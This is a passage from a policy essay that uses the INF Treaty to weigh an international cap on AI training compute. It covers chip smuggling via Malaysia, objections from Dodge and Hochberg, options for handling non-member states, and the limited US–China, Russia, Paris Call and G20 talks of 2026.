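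Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The INF Treaty offers a modest precedent in West Germany, which promised separately to scrap its 72 Pershing missiles.

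Some chips also reach countries that are denied them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. Running at full speed, they could reach the draft's training limit in about three hours. Some of the money presumably paid for other equipment, but even a small fraction of those chips would be enough to break the limit.

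If China signed the agreement, it would have good reason to help stop such smuggling, and the agreement would also cover its chip industry. Outside the agreement, China would be a large customer with money, engineers and a growing domestic supply of chips. Members would therefore have the most leverage over outsiders if China were one of them.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the current chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think ten years is possible only with much stricter controls. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, but an AI agreement that relied on denying chips would probably have to bring in the main outsiders within its first decade.

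A freeze could also unintentionally help states outside the agreement. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), but if American companies bought fewer because they could no longer train larger models, manufacturers would look for other buyers. Controls on chip sales would therefore have to start on the same day as the limits on training.

### The argument against counting and capping

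Some analysts think that AI does not suit a treaty of this kind at all. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and the paper argues that none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the part of the paper that contains this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.)

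They also expect China to cheat. American companies would be legally bound to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would decide for itself which rules to enforce. In their view, a limit would therefore slow only the United States, which is ahead. They want the United States to build as fast as it can and to deny chips, tools, software and remote computing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

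The point about purpose is a serious objection to any agreement on how people use AI. It is a weaker objection to a compute threshold, which would apply to every large training run, whatever the model was for. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so that inspectors did not have to determine what a missile carried.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would also require much of the counting they consider impossible, because Washington can't keep chips from China without knowing where they go. They concede that today's controls have many gaps, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Inspections inside Chinese data centres would probably reveal more than customs checks in Singapore.

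The paper's warning about cheating has better support from the INF record, since by the American account Russia broke the treaty for about a decade while the United States kept to it. The damage was limited because American ships and aircraft could hit the same targets. A signatory that held back its AI models while a rival trained better ones in secret might have no such substitute. This risk supports strong inspections and quick responses. It would be a decisive argument against an agreement only if inspections could not work, and the paper claims this but gives little evidence for it.

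Two other differences make states outside an AI agreement harder to manage than states outside the INF Treaty were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, who pointed out that governments led nuclear weapons development, while private companies lead in AI, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A company that disliked an agreement's limits could try to move its researchers to a country outside it. It would still need chips, so the concentration of chip supply is relevant here too.

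### Four ways of handling an outsider

China had no reason to join a wider INF ban because it would have given up its best missiles and received nothing it needed. Persuading other states to join an AI agreement would be easier. Members could offer access to chips, which nearly every government wants, and most newcomers would give up little in return, since a country that has never trained a leading model loses only the option of doing so later.

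The more a country outside an agreement has built, the more it must give up to join, so the best time to invite it is early. Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz drew a similar lesson from the INF case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, advising negotiators to include as many relevant countries as possible from the beginning. The United States and Russia made their appeal in 2007, twenty years after the treaty was signed, when several of the countries they addressed already had the missiles.

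Offering chips to countries that join has its own risk, because a country could join, get the chips and then leave with them. Dodge and Hochberg point to the precedent of Atoms for Peace, the American programme announced in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this risk by making chipmaking equipment harder to obtain than chips, even for members. Members could reduce the risk further by giving newcomers remote access to chips in someone else's data centre, because the host could switch off that access.

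Chips might not satisfy a government that wants its own leading model. Ron Huisken expected a global missile ban to draw complaints about haves and have-nots. An AI freeze would invite the same complaint, because the United States and China would keep the models they had already trained while everyone else promised not to match them. Giving such a government a seat on the council would help, but each new member would add another veto.

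Tying the limit to the outsider's level would address Admiral Harris's complaint about China. The signatories could agree, for example, to stay at twice the level of the strongest outsider. In the model, the freeze would then last one year against a fast outsider and two against one denied chips. After that, the limit would have to rise as fast as the outsider grew. The agreement would have delayed the race and perhaps slowed it, and neither signatory would need to leave to keep its lead over the outsider.

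A floating limit matched to China's force would have undone most of what the INF Treaty achieved. It would have allowed each party about 3,100 missiles by 2024, more than the two had destroyed between them. A floating limit also requires reliable information about a country that has not agreed to any inspections. Under an AI agreement between them, the United States and China would each have their own intelligence about that country, and each would benefit from a high estimate whenever it wanted to train a larger model.

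The signatories could put joint pressure on an outsider only if they wanted the same thing from it, and the INF parties never quite did. The United States declined to back Russia's outline of a global ban, and Russian technology had helped Iran and North Korea build missiles. With AI, the awkward cases would be states friendly to one of the signatories. Washington would have to threaten sanctions against Britain, France or Japan if they exceeded the limit, and Beijing would have to do the same to Russia.

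Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their draft's threat of force would be hard to believe if made against Britain, France or Russia, which all have nuclear weapons. Withholding chips is the more credible threat because the signatories would lose only sales. It would work best early, while an outsider still had few chips.

Scheduled renegotiation would let the signatories respond to an outsider without leaving the agreement. Blair and Schwartz proposed a "Changing Circumstances Clause" that any party could invoke. If the parties then failed to revise the treaty within a fixed period, it would lapse automatically. Russia would very probably have invoked such a clause in 2007, when it was complaining about its neighbours' missiles. That might have produced an exception for Russia or ended the treaty about a decade early. Either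 way, Moscow would have had less reason to develop the 9M729 in secret.

The automatic lapse is the weak part for AI. Either signatory could start the countdown, refuse every revision and then be free of the limit, which amounts to withdrawal. The prospect of a lapse would also encourage both to prepare for a race during the talks. It would be safer for the limit to stay in force, or to rise by an amount agreed in advance, if the talks failed. An agreement would need such a rule from the start because, given the catch-up times above, a conference every three years could easily meet too late.

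### Who is missing from the talks of 2026

Governments have so far discussed much more modest things than a limit on training, in groups that overlap only partly.

| Talks | Taking part | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | All other governments, including the chip suppliers Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Reported talks on AI in nuclear arsenals, November 2026 | United States, Russia, China | Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
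| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | The G20 countries, if they agree | Taiwan, and most smaller states |

Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the two leaders met. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called the new forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both said it was for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

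Russia joined separate talks about nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals before their leaders met in Shenzhen. Negotiators reportedly turned to the subject after two other topics, the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons, had largely dropped off the agenda. The United States and China had already reached an understanding in 2024 about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, so Russia's participation would have been new.

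The Shenzhen talks produced few public results. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this.

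The missing nuclear powers matter less here than missing states would in an agreement on computing power. A government that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons reduces the danger of an accidental launch, and does not fall behind, whether or not Pakistan does the same. The same is true of a channel for reporting incidents. The INF Treaty could similarly leave out Britain and France because their much smaller forces did not change what the two superpowers needed. Current diplomacy has concentrated on the subjects where outsiders do the least harm, which is probably why it could start with so few countries.

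The Paris Call includes companies as signatories, which the INF Treaty had no reason to do. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the companies promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, so the agreement covers some of the leading developers even though its member states have little computing power. But the companies can presumably drop a voluntary promise whenever a competitor that did not sign, such as Google or Meta, pulls ahead.

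Britain hopes to bring in more governments. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact". The aims are that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is used for good. The British AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

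The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, so most of the countries that could train a leading model would take part. The Netherlands would be represented only through the European Union, and Taiwan would not be represented. None of the four aims is a numerical limit, so a country would gain little by staying out. If the compact added a limit on training, the other G20 members would have to decide what to offer the United States, which has the most to give up and could manage without them.
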